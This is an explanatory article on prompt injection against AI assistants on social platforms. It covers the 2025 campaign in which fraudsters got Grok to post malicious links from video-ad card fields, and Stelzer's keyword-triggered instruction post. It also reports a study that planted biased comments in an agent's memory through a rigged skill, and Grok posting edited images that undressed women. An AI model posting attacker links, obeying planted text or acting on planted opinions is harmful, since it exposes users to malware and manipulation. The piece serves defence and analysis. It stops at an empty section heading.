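# Prompt injection through images, video and metadata in social-platform AI assistants

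## What does an AI assistant in a social feed read?

A social-platform assistant is an AI built into a social network to read posts and answer users, in public or in private. xAI's Grok does this on X (formerly Twitter), and Meta AI does it on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. People ask these assistants to explain a joke, say whether a video is genuine, or summarize a long argument in the replies. To answer, the assistant has to read what strangers wrote, and often has to look at their photos and videos too. It can do that if it runs on a multimodal model, which takes in images, video or sound as well as text.

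Some strangers write text intended for the assistant to read. In prompt injection, an attacker gets a language model to follow their instructions instead of those of its user or developer, and a public post is an easy place to leave such instructions. Attackers can also simply use an assistant to repeat their content. In September 2025, fraudsters got Grok to repeat malicious links from a little-noticed data field under video ads on X.

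### One row of tokens

A language model receives a post as part of a longer prompt, not as a separate object the way a browser does. Software around the model assembles this prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools the model may call, the user's question, and whatever posts or web pages the software has fetched. The software then splits the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. Pictures enter the same sequence as numbers computed from their pixels. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) states that, as a result, "instruction and data are the same substance" for a model.

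Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's text more weight than a stranger's. But the markers are only more tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no separate program enforces. Rijo calls this kind of ranking "a preference, not a partition." The weakness seems hard to avoid, because a model can't translate or summarise a post unless the post's words affect what it writes next, and attackers exploit that same influence.

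The name for the problem is older than most of the products it now affects. On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a sentence and obeyed the sentence instead. A day later the software developer Simon Willison gave the trick its name. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products by gluing a user's text onto a prewritten prompt, and compared the result to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a piece of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. (The security firm Preamble had reported the flaw privately to OpenAI that May, according to Rijo, under the name "command injection".)

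Programmers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but one GPT-3 model that already accepted an instruction and an input as separate fields still followed instructions in the input. By April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

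Willison's post also describes what may be the first wave of prompt injection attacks on a social network. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Users quickly hijacked it, and one got it to announce, under the company's name, that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In that case the attackers were talking to the bot themselves, which makes it direct prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection works through content the model reads while doing a task, such as a post, web page or image, rather than through the user's message. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed that text hidden from a web page's human visitors could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a visitor had it read the page. The attacker needs no contact with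 the victim or the assistant. He leaves the text somewhere and waits for a user's question to lead the model to read it.

Greshake and colleagues compared letting an assistant read untrusted text to running a stranger's code. They listed social media posts among the places where attackers could leave instructions, and built an example with the instructions hidden in an image. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues have since explored the same route in *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), using text that people barely notice.

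### What one post contains

An account might post a forty-second video of a flooded street, with the caption "Harbour Road this morning" and a link to a local news site. A person scrolling past sees the caption, some moving water and a small preview of the article, but a model could receive much more.

| What may reach the model | Who controls it | What a person scrolling past sees |
|---|---|---|
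| Post text | The author | All of it, or the first lines |
| Replies, and any posts it quotes or answers | Anyone who joins in | A few, usually after a tap |
| Sampled frames (stills taken from the video) | The author | Each one for a fraction of a second |
| Transcript of the sound | The author, by way of speech-recognition software | Captions, if they are on |
| Alt text (a description for people who can't see the media) | The author | Usually nothing |
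| Card fields | The author or advertiser, within the platform's forms | Small print beside the media |
| File metadata | Whoever made or edited the file | Nothing |
| Preview metadata | The owner of the linked site | A title, a picture, perhaps a line of description |

People use "metadata" for all of the last three rows, but the three kinds are found in quite different places, and a defence for one does little for the others.

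A card field is a piece of data the platform stores and shows with a post's media, such as the "From:" line under a video on X. Because the field is in the platform's own database, the platform can check it, restrict it or scan it for links. Users can also see it if they look.

File metadata is stored inside the media file. A photograph's EXIF fields, for example, record the camera, the time and often the place, and can also hold free text. Users don't see this metadata in the feed. Large platforms commonly strip much of it when they process an upload, so an attacker can't count on it reaching a model.

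Preview metadata consists of tags in a web page, such as OpenGraph tags, that platforms use to build link previews. For example, the page header of Rijo's article on prompt injection has OpenGraph tags for a title, a two-sentence description and the address of a picture, and it repeats the title and description in tags meant for Twitter. The platform does not control the server that holds these tags, so whoever runs the linked site can write anything in them, including text that appears nowhere on the visible page.

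Platforms mostly do not disclose which of the eight rows a real assistant gets. For Grok, the closest answer is in xAI's *X Search*, a documentation page for outside developers, updated in October 2026. It describes a tool with which Grok can search posts by keyword or meaning, look up users, and fetch a post together with the posts above it and the replies below. Grok can also view images and videos in the posts it finds if the developer turns on those options, which are off by default. The page does not mention card fields, alt text or file metadata. It covers the developers' tool, which may differ from what X gives the @grok account that users see in threads.

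xAI, whose GitHub page now carries the name SpaceXAI, publishes its prompts for that account, which most companies don't do, but the record is imperfect. In July 2025 Willison noticed that a line xAI had blamed for a series of antisemitic replies appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, and he attributed the omission to a manual updating process. Even a complete prompt contains the developer's instructions and may not show which parts of a stranger's post the assistant receives with them.

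### Calling the assistant, and where the answer goes

X users can ask Grok a question in two ways. If they mention @grok in a post or reply, the assistant answers publicly in the thread from its own account, where anyone can read it. If they tap the Grok button on a post, a chat opens on their own screen. In March 2025, Grok began answering posts that tagged it, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. The @grok account behaves much like any other and follows no ordinary users, so people with protected accounts get no answer when they tag it, as Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) explains.

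Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Grok answered about 62% of such requests over the three months they studied. X has since kept adding ways for posts to reach Grok. Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, describes bots that search posts and brand mentions for marketers.

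Meta AI appears in more places, most of them private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced the model that now runs the assistant, places the assistant in search bars, group chats and posts. Users can mute its chats but cannot turn it off, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Facebook also has a search tab called AI Mode, announced in June 2026. It composes answers from public content across Meta's apps, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's New Facebook 'AI Mode' Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*. Users may never see the posts that shaped an answer.

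Meta has copied the Grok arrangement on Threads. In May 2026 it began testing an account, @meta.ai, that replies in public when someone tags it. Social Media Today reported that the test covered Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and that the replies were text-only and open to anyone in the app. Fielding (2026) reported in *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* that Meta brought the assistant to direct messages on Threads in July. The rollout was worldwide, and users can send the assistant posts, images, links and videos, according to Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026). The public test was still limited to a few markets at that point.

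YouTube, Reddit and LinkedIn started with AI features that showed their answers only to the person who asked. In late 2023, YouTube began testing a button that opens a chat about the video on screen. Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, summarizes Reddit's posts and comments and links back to them. LinkedIn has offered paying members AI-written takeaways on posts in their feed. All three features work from material that other members supplied.

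### Who writes, who asks, who reads

Indirect prompt injection, as described in 2023, involves an attacker who writes the content and a user who asks a question and is harmed as a result. When an assistant replies publicly, the attack can also affect other people who read the answer. They didn't ask the question, may not have looked closely at the original post, and see a statement from the platform's own assistant. Greshake and colleagues worried that users might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email. Readers seem likely to give a platform's official bot the same trust.

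Public replies also allow the attacker and the asker to be the same person. When someone tricks a private assistant into saying something foul, usually only he sees it, but a public assistant's reply is visible to others. In May 2025 X users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted edited pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* pointed out that the results appeared in the thread for anyone reading the responses. These requests involved no hidden instruction, but an injection would use the same public replies to reach other users.

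Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, so a hijacked reply won't necessarily reach a large audience. But the median describes only a typical reply, and an attacker can choose a post that is already popular or pay to promote one.

Private answers carry a different risk, exfiltration, which means sending a user's private data to an attacker. Only one person sees a private answer, but the assistant may have more private data to expose. In May 2026, Meta began testing "side chats", which let a member of a group chat ask about the group's conversation and get an answer that nobody else in the group sees, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* To answer, the model has to read the conversation, including any text from outsiders that members have pasted into it. Exfiltration also requires a way to send the data out, and an assistant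 that can only write text to one screen may not have one.

A social feed is exposed because anyone can post in it immediately and for free. An attacker who wants a search assistant to read a web page has to get that page to rank, but on a social network he can reply directly beneath the post people are asking about. Users' habits also help the attacker. About a fifth of the interactions that Mei and colleagues classified were fact-checking requests, which were more common deep in a thread than at its start. This suggests that users regularly point the assistant at material they already distrust, surrounded by text from many other people.

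An attacker may not even need to be in the thread. When Grok 3 came out in early 2025, it appeared to search X for relevant posts as part of every response. Willison, in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, called this one of the "most hostile environments I could imagine" for such attacks, and described a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer. Stelzer had posted an instruction together with a nonsense word that occurred nowhere else. When someone later used that word in a question to Grok, the search found Stelzer's post and the model followed its instruction to write a haiku praising a product. This was a harmless test of a model that xAI has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how often the trick would work today. The design still includes a search over posts that anyone can write.

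Restricting an assistant's sources only partly keeps out text from strangers. xAI lets developers limit Grok's keyword and semantic searches to a short list of accounts they trust, but the limit does not apply when the model fetches a whole thread. The thread can still include a stranger's reply to a trusted account's post.

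## How did fraudsters get Grok to post links hidden in video ads?

On 3 September 2025 Nati Tal, the head of Guardio Labs, the research arm of a browser security company, described on X a fraud that was running on X itself. Fraudsters were promoting videos as ads, putting a malicious link in a card field under the video, and then asking Grok where the video came from. Grok answered with the link. Tal called the technique "Grokking". (Machine-learning researchers already used the word for something unrelated, a network that suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data.)

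The scheme is a form of malvertising, the use of paid advertisements to lead people to malware or fraud. Malvertising is much older than AI assistants, but getting the platform's own assistant to post the link was new.

### From the ad to the malware

The fraudsters first had to get around X's restrictions on links in ads. The Hacker News reported that promoted posts could contain only text, images or video. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, called this a ban on links.

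X probably does not ban links in ads outright. It offers advertisers a button that takes viewers to their website, and Make Tech Easier described links in ads as allowed once X has approved them. X's *Quality policy* requires the page behind an ad to comply with all of X's advertising rules, and forbids automatic downloads. Someone sending people to malware therefore needed to put the link somewhere X did not check.

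The fraudsters put their link in the video card of a promoted post, in the small "From:" line below the player. Legitimate ads have this line too. According to X's developer documentation, a promoted post can include a card with an image or a video. The fraudsters chose videos with adult content as bait. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, Tal called it a mystery how such ads passed X's review.

Tal wrote that X did not scan for malicious links at all. Most of the press reported that X "apparently" did not scan this field. The hedge is warranted because nobody outside X can inspect its scanner, and Tal could observe only that bad links got through. X might have scanned the field and missed them, for instance because the addresses were too new for its blocklist or because the sites showed a harmless page to suspected scanners.

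Next, someone replied to the ad, tagged @grok and asked where the video was from. In the report that Digitpatrox reposted as *Threat actors abuse X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, BleepingComputer said the fraudsters probably asked the question themselves. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025) states that they asked it from another account. The method would have worked just as well if a curious viewer had asked.

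The fraudsters' question to Grok would not have looked odd either. Mei and colleagues, whose sample of Grok conversations covers the weeks of the campaign, saw many users ask Grok for more information about performers in adult content. In 36.7% of their sample, the user had tagged Grok in a direct reply to the thread's first post, as the fraudsters did. Nothing in the wording was malicious. The "From:" line contained an address but no command, so it is debatable whether this was prompt injection.

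Grok then posted a public reply with the full address as a clickable link. The reply is some of the best public evidence about what the @grok account receives, because it shows that Grok could read at least one card field in September 2025.

Guardio told The Hacker News that the links led to dubious advertising networks through "smartlinks", rather than straight to malware. A smartlink is an address that an ad network gives to someone who sends it visitors. The network pays that person for the traffic and decides what each visitor sees. Guardio judged that the domains all belonged to one traffic distribution system, which is software that sorts visitors, typically by country, device and browser, and sends them to different destinations.

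Some of those destinations were fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the test a website uses to check that a visitor is human. Following the instructions on the page leads the visitor to do something harmful, such as running a command on their own computer. Other destinations delivered information-stealing malware, which typically copies saved passwords and login cookies and sends them to a criminal. WeLiveSecurity also mentions forms that collect login details.

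If the fraudsters earned their money through smartlinks, they were selling clicks, and they may not have made the malware or even known which pages their visitors would reach. Two people who clicked the same link could also have landed on different pages, which would make it hard to count the victims even with full access to the link.

### How large was the campaign?

Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days. Each had made hundreds or thousands of similar posts, and they seemed to keep posting for several days until X suspended them.

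If these figures are accurate, there were tens of thousands of posts, since two hundred accounts with two hundred posts each would make 40,000. But Guardio gave no breakdown. Some of the posts may have been paid ads and others ordinary posts. Not all of them got an answer from Grok, and the number that did is unknown.

Tal mentioned a post "with millions of impressions", and Hackread's *Scammers Exploit Grok AI With Video Ad Scam to Push Malware* reported that some campaigns had over 5 million views. An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen, so one person can account for several. More importantly, these figures seem to count views of the ads, not of Grok's replies underneath. Someone who scrolled past the video without opening the thread would normally not have seen the link.

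Some coverage confused ad impressions with site visits. Gonzales (2025), in *Cybercriminals 'Grok' Their Way Past X's Defenses to Spread Malware*, wrote that the method had already exposed millions of people to malicious websites. Guardio's figures don't support this, because millions of ad impressions don't show how many people visited the site.

No one, including Guardio, has published a count of clicks, infected devices, stolen accounts or money lost. X could probably provide the number of clicks, because it routes links in posts through its own link shortener, but it has not done so. Based on public information, the campaign could have harmed a few dozen people or many thousands.

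The fraudsters kept going across hundreds of accounts even though ads cost money, which is weak, indirect evidence that the scheme made money. It is weak because criminals sometimes run ads with hijacked accounts or stolen cards, and a campaign can then be worth running even if hardly anyone clicks.

### What did Grok's account add?

X's restriction applied to promoted posts, not ordinary replies, so the fraudsters could have posted the link under the ad themselves. Any estimate of what Grok added should compare its reply with one from the fraudsters' own account.

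Fraudsters may have used Grok partly to avoid moderation. A reply with a link from a new account looks like spam, and X can hide it or suspend the account. X is much less likely to suspend Grok. Tal and the press stressed that Grok's account also gave the link more reach, more trust and a better standing with search engines, but none of these advantages is as well established as the coverage suggests.

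#### Reach

Tal wrote that the link was "spreading straight into millions of feeds and search results". Researchers have measured how much attention Grok's replies usually get, using three separate collections of posts from 2025. The collections are by Mei and colleagues; Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*; and Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*.

| Study | Period in 2025 | What it covers | Attention to Grok's replies |
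|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May | 169,137 Grok replies | Median of 44 impressions and no likes |
| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November | 35,375 Grok replies, checked after 48 hours | Median of 20 views, mean of 147; mean of 0.78 likes |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October | 182,707 threads, with replies by Grok and by people | Mean of 38.8 likes, against 54.5 for people's replies |

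The first two studies suggest that the answers reach very few people. Bobek and colleagues concluded that the main reader of an answer is the person who asked the question. In this scheme, that person was probably the fraudster, who already had the link.

In Mei and colleagues' data, the posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304 views, roughly 2,000 times the median for Grok's replies. At that ratio, Grok's reply beneath an ad with 5 million views would get about 2,500. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another, but it suggests that far fewer people may have seen the link than "millions of impressions" implies.

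A fraudster may do better than the typical user. Mei and colleagues attribute the low numbers partly to timing, since people tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most of the attention had probably passed. A fraudster can tag Grok within minutes and keep paying to show the ad afterwards. None of the three studies looked at ads separately, so how much this helps is unknown.

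Fraudsters can also get more views by posting many replies. The mean of 147 views per reply is the right figure for estimating the total, because it includes the few replies that do very well. At that rate, 10,000 replies containing the link would collect about 1.5 million views. This may be why the accounts posted so relentlessly.

The third study found 38.8 likes per Grok reply, while Mei and colleagues found fewer than one. The most likely reason is that the third study contains more large threads. Its comparison within threads is more useful. After allowing for each conversation's popularity, Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than those written by people. So there is no sign that Grok's name by itself attracts more engagement than a person's would.

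However, likes and replies don't measure clicks well, because someone who follows a link to an adult video is not very likely to like it publicly. The evidence suggests that a reply from Grok doesn't automatically reach a large audience, but it leaves open how well a reply does under a heavily promoted ad.

#### Trust

Tal described @grok as a "system-trusted" account. SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) likewise stated that @grok's replies carry extra credibility because it is a verified account belonging to the platform. This is plausible, and there is some evidence that people rely on Grok's answers.

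Many users ask Grok to check whether claims are true. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that this was the most common request about posts in the bot's first six months on X. Migliarini and colleagues found users calling on it as an authority in arguments about elections, wars and vaccines.

The answers also change what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. This did not happen with Perplexity, a rival assistant that also answered questions on X. Grok's name therefore does not seem to add the same credibility with everyone.

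Other users distrust Grok. Mei and colleagues found criticism of it in 7.9% of interactions and positive comments in 3.9%. Some critics called it a mouthpiece for Elon Musk, X's owner, and others thought the mainstream media had captured it. Bobek and colleagues note that they did not measure trust, but 76.8% of the users in their data called on Grok only once, which does not suggest deep reliance.

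People who rely on Grok often have little to check its answers against. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of the answers they recovered named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. Readers used to such answers might welcome a link as helpful, though the study did not test this.

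All of this research is about beliefs, but the fraudsters needed clicks, and changing your mind about a headline is different from following a link to an unfamiliar site. The people who clicked may also have cared little who posted the link. They wanted the rest of the video and might have followed a link from anyone. A simple experiment could settle this by showing two groups the same link under the same video, posted by Grok for one group and by an ordinary account for the other, and comparing the clicks. No published study appears to have done this.

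#### Search ranking

Tal also argued that Grok's reply improved the link's "SEO and domain reputation". SEO, or search engine optimization, means trying to get a page to rank higher in search results. Search engines count links from respected sites in a page's favor, so a link from a prominent account on X could in principle help the site it points to.

This is the weakest of the three claims. Large platforms commonly tag links in users' posts to ask search engines not to count them as recommendations, because spammers used to exploit them. Grok's reply may also not stay up for long. When Mei and colleagues checked again after 48 hours, about 15% of Grok's replies were gone, and their spot checks suggested that most of these had disappeared along with the post that prompted them. If suspending an account has the same effect as deleting its posts, the link would disappear once X suspended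 the fraudster. Neither Tal nor the press reported a search ranking or reputation score from before and after Grok posted a link.

### How good is the evidence?

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Tal and Guardio, so the many articles about Grokking are not independent confirmations of it. The Hacker News and BleepingComputer each got some details from them directly. The other outlets mostly retold Tal's posts, and several articles used Tal's screenshots. Hackread and SecureWorld quoted outside experts, including Ben Hutchison of the security firm Black Duck, who said the technique handed attackers a "megaphone". But the experts commented on how the trick works, and neither article mentions that they had examined any of the accounts.

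Later accounts also dropped some of the caution. BleepingComputer wrote "(likely) the same actors", but Hackread wrote "the same attackers". Gonzales described the content as something X does not vet, while the original reporting said only that X apparently did not scan the field.

Guardio sells protection against malicious websites, so it benefits when a story like this spreads. That is a reason to be careful with its numbers, but not much of a reason to doubt the mechanism, because Grok's replies were public and anyone on X could have looked at them that week. X also had a strong motive to deny the story if it was false, and there is no record that it did. It seems safe to believe that Grok repeated malicious links from the "From:" field many times. The numbers of accounts and posts come only from Guardio. The reports don't name the domains or the malware, so outsiders can't use them to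 check the last part of the attack chain.

### What happened afterwards?

Tal reported the problem to X. According to BleepingComputer, he got only unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had received his report, and X did not answer the outlet's questions before publication.

ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, wrote on 5 September that fixes were under way, citing BleepingComputer. But the reposted BleepingComputer text lists only possible fixes, such as scanning every field for links, which ThaiCERT may have mistaken for plans.

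The suspensions that Guardio observed are the only response from X on record. Neither X nor xAI seems to have commented publicly on the campaign or announced changes to the "From:" field, ad scanning, or how Grok handles links. No published report appears to describe anyone using the same method in 2026. X may have fixed the problem without announcing it, the fraudsters may have found something more profitable, or nobody may have looked for new cases.

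X first widened access to Grok and later restricted it. According to Mei and colleagues, xAI opened the @grok feature to all users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for non-paying users. The fraudsters' throwaway accounts may have benefited, since this was about a month before Tal's posts. By October 2026, as Wack and Warren note, Grok was answering only paying subscribers at times of high demand. That makes the scheme a little more expensive at busy hours, but there is no sign that X introduced the limit to deter fraud, and fraudsters who already pay for ads can probably afford a subscription.

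An outsider could test whether the gap is still open by promoting a video with a harmless address in its "From:" line and asking Grok where the video is from. Nobody seems to have published the result of such a test.

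## Is it prompt injection if the hidden content gives no order?

In the 2025 campaign, neither the "From:" line nor the question to Grok included an instruction to ignore the model's developer. Grok correctly gave the source named in the ad, and in doing so posted a malicious link for criminals.

Some security writers call this indirect prompt injection. It also resembles a much older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for a person who lacks it. The label matters because a company that thinks its problem is hidden instructions will build a tool to detect them, and that tool would miss this case, which contained none.

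### The case for calling it injection

WeLiveSecurity gives the Grok case as an example of indirect prompt injection, but the case doesn't quite fit its own definition. It describes prompt injection as giving a bot "malicious instructions disguised as legitimate user prompts", whereas in its account of the Grok case, the bot is given a malicious link rather than an instruction.

A broader definition of prompt injection, one that doesn't require an instruction, fits better. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first again in the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new edition counts any input that alters a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. According to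 a guide to the list by Respan (2026), a company that sells AI security testing, the input can be an image, a sound track, a video or something the model saved to memory earlier, and people don't have to be able to see it.

The best argument for the broad definition is that a plain statement can steer a model as well as a command can. NVIDIA describes an assistant that looks up stored text before it answers, using a database that contains the sentence "Jim's favorite book is The Hobbit". When a user asks for Jim's favorite book, the model answers *The Hobbit*. That is normal operation, but anyone able to change the sentence would control the answer without giving an order. Attackers can also reword many commands as statements, such as by writing that a website is the official source instead of telling an assistant to recommend it. If only commands counted as prompt injection, this rewording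 would be enough to exclude an attack from the definition.

However, the same argument would make a restaurant's outdated phone number a prompt injection if an assistant repeated it. Grok's behavior may also have been intended, since xAI presumably wants Grok to answer questions about a post from the data in the post, even though xAI did not intend the result.

OWASP seems to have mostly instructions in mind. Its previous entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, has a similarly broad definition, but eight of its nine example scenarios involve an instruction or a malicious prompt, and the other involves a string of seemingly meaningless characters. The 2026 list also has a separate entry for improper output handling, which means failing to check what a model writes before passing it on. An unchecked link in a public reply arguably belongs there at least as much as under prompt injection.

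Other companies' definitions also vary. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes carefully crafted prompts that override the developer's instructions. CrowdStrike's *What is prompt injection?* counts any input, including links, that manipulates a model into unintended actions. But CrowdStrike's poster *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* defines the attack as one in which "attacker instructions manipulate models".

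### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep a statistics file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the output file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

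The user typed a file name, not a command, where the compiler expected a file name, much as the fraudsters on X put an address where the platform expected one. Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and the operators, and no way to keep the two apart.

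Grok is in a similar position. It answers any user who asks, using data supplied by the post's author, and posts the answer with the authority of the platform's own account. This reading is attractive mainly because it explains how the system could work as designed and still cause harm.

Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes the output using only the user's rights. Hardy rejected having the compiler check for sensitive file names, since someone would have to update the check whenever a new file appeared. By analogy, text that Grok takes from an ad could keep the ad's restrictions. If the advertiser may not post an address as a link, Grok's reply would not turn it into one, and Grok would not have to judge whether the address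 was malicious.

The analogy is imperfect. Hardy's user presumably had no right to overwrite the billing file directly, whereas the fraudsters could have posted their link in an ordinary reply. They used Grok mainly for its reputation, which is not a permission that an operating system can check, and for its protection from suspension.

It also matters who asked Grok about the video. *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025), a post to a mailing list, poses a related puzzle in which Alice asks Bob's service which of her files to update, Bob names the wrong one, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher, replied that this was "a malicious trustee" and not a confused deputy, because Alice had in effect given Bob authority over her data. The person who asked Grok was probably a fraudster, which would put him in the position of Hardy's user.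 If it was a curious viewer instead, Grok was more like Alice, relying on an advertiser for a fact.

An attack can involve both prompt injection and a confused deputy. Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* gives an example from May 2025, in which a malicious post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, got an AI agent to leak data from private projects. This was prompt injection because the attacker's text redirected the agent, and the agent was a confused deputy because it used access that the attacker lacked. The Grok case also involves borrowed authority, at least loosely, but nothing redirected the model, so it seems clearer to call it a confused deputy case and keep "prompt injection" for content that gives the model an instruction.

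OWASP's advice applies whether or not hidden content that gives no order counts as prompt injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new edition telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

### Planted opinions in an agent's memory

The Grok campaign planted a link, but opinions can also influence a model without giving it an order. In *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper prepared for a 2027 web conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested whether social media comments containing no instructions could bias the later answers of OpenClaw, an AI agent. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and keeps notes in a memory file, which the model receives with later requests. In their scenario, the user has the agent summarize trending posts and comments every day.

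The attacker posts comments that start on the thread's topic and then drift to an opinion about something else, such as a brand or a candidate. The comments carry a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers are unlikely to notice. The attacker also publishes a "skill", an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task, and the user installs it to get the daily summaries. The skill picks out the watermarked comments and has the agent save each one with a note about the decisions the comment might inform.

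So the attack does include an instruction, but it is in the skill, not in anything posted on the social network. The skill itself contains no opinion. It specifies what the agent should keep, and the bias comes from the comments.

The researchers built a private imitation of a social network and posted nothing on a live platform. They filled the imitation with discussions based on Reddit threads and created 7,000 comments about brands, celebrity dating rumors, US policy and elections. They ran OpenClaw on six smaller models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7) and on the larger GPT-5.5.

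Of the 7,000 comments, 6,686 (95.5%) got into memory. The rate ranged from 93.0% for the celebrity rumors to 99.0% for comments about politicians. The overall rate measures how reliably the attacker's skill recognized the attacker's own watermark, and no model read the comments to judge whether they were worth remembering.

The researchers then asked the agent for recommendations and opinions on the same topics. With the planted comments in memory, the six smaller models took the attacker's side in 97.9% of answers on average, compared with 17.9% with an empty memory. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. GPT-5.5 was swayed less often when it summarized emails. Favorable comments in memory biased a third of its summaries about celebrities and half of those about politics. But when it drafted emails for a user who had expressed no view, at least 93% of the drafts favored the attacker's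 position.

The comments were much less effective without the rigged skill. When the researchers removed the watermark check and the added notes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the attacker's side in only 3% to 22% of answers, depending on the topic. On three of the four topics, this was below the rate for the same model with an empty memory, so the comments didn't help the attacker there. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the many ordinary comments in the feed. An outsider presumably can't install a skill in Grok or Meta AI, so this result is more relevant to social-platform assistants than the one with the rigged skill.

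They also tested real Reddit comments, without a watermark, from 120 threads. With an empty memory, 45.0% of the agent's answers leaned in the direction being tested. This rose to 55.0% after the agent saved a summary of all the comments, and to 73.3% when it saved only the comments on one side. The rise from 45% to 55% amounts to 12 answers, and for celebrities the share fell. This is weak evidence that ordinary discussion biases an agent, and somewhat better evidence that selective memory does.

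A model's existing knowledge offers some protection. Planted support for well-known conspiracy theories about historical events succeeded in 28% of answers, but in 63% after the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones. Grok would have had little such protection in the 2025 campaign, because a model is unlikely to know where an obscure video came from.

The study's most useful result for platforms comes from a test of a filter that uses a language model to look for malicious instructions. The filter flagged all 7,000 comments when the researchers added an explicit instruction to record the opinion, but only seven without it. The filter was working as designed, since the comments without the added instruction contained no instructions for it to find.

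Seo and colleagues propose a different filter, which checks new memory entries for one-sided content. It caught 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. But the harmless entries came from comments that the researchers had selected as neutral. A real feed is full of sincere, one-sided opinions, which the filter would presumably flag too. OpenClaw seems to be moving toward a rule that, like Hardy's remedy, depends on where text came from and not on its wording. According to an automated review of the researchers' bug report, the development version marks memory entries from untrusted sources and keeps them out of lasting memory, although this protection had not reached the released version by August 2026.

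### What could a detector of instructions catch?

Attacks on an assistant can be sorted by whether the content contains an instruction and whether a person can see it.

| Instruction to the model? | Visible to a person? | Examples | Could a detector of instructions catch it in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fabian Stelzer's post telling Grok 3 to write a haiku | Yes |
| Yes | No, or barely | White text on a white web page; a prompt hidden in an image | Yes, if it receives what the model receives |
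| No | Yes | The link in the "From:" line; the planted comments | No |
| No | No, or barely | A false description in alt text; small pixel changes that make a model misidentify a picture | No |

A detector can miss hidden instructions because it may not get the same material as the model. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a post on a Taiwanese developer forum, points out that a model may receive a shrunken copy of an image, or its file name and description along with the pixels. A detector that reads only the text of a post would miss an instruction written in the picture.

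The "From:" line counts as a visible attack because anyone who looked could read it. Hiding content from people and hiding it from a detector are separate problems for an attacker, and the fraudsters didn't have to solve either one completely.

When the hidden content gives no instruction, a defender has to look for other signs of an attack. The platform can test a malicious link by comparing the address with a blocklist or visiting the site. A planted opinion is harder to test because it may match word for word what a sincere user would write, and then the only evidence against it is the behavior of the account that posted it.

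## How can an image carry instructions that people do not notice?

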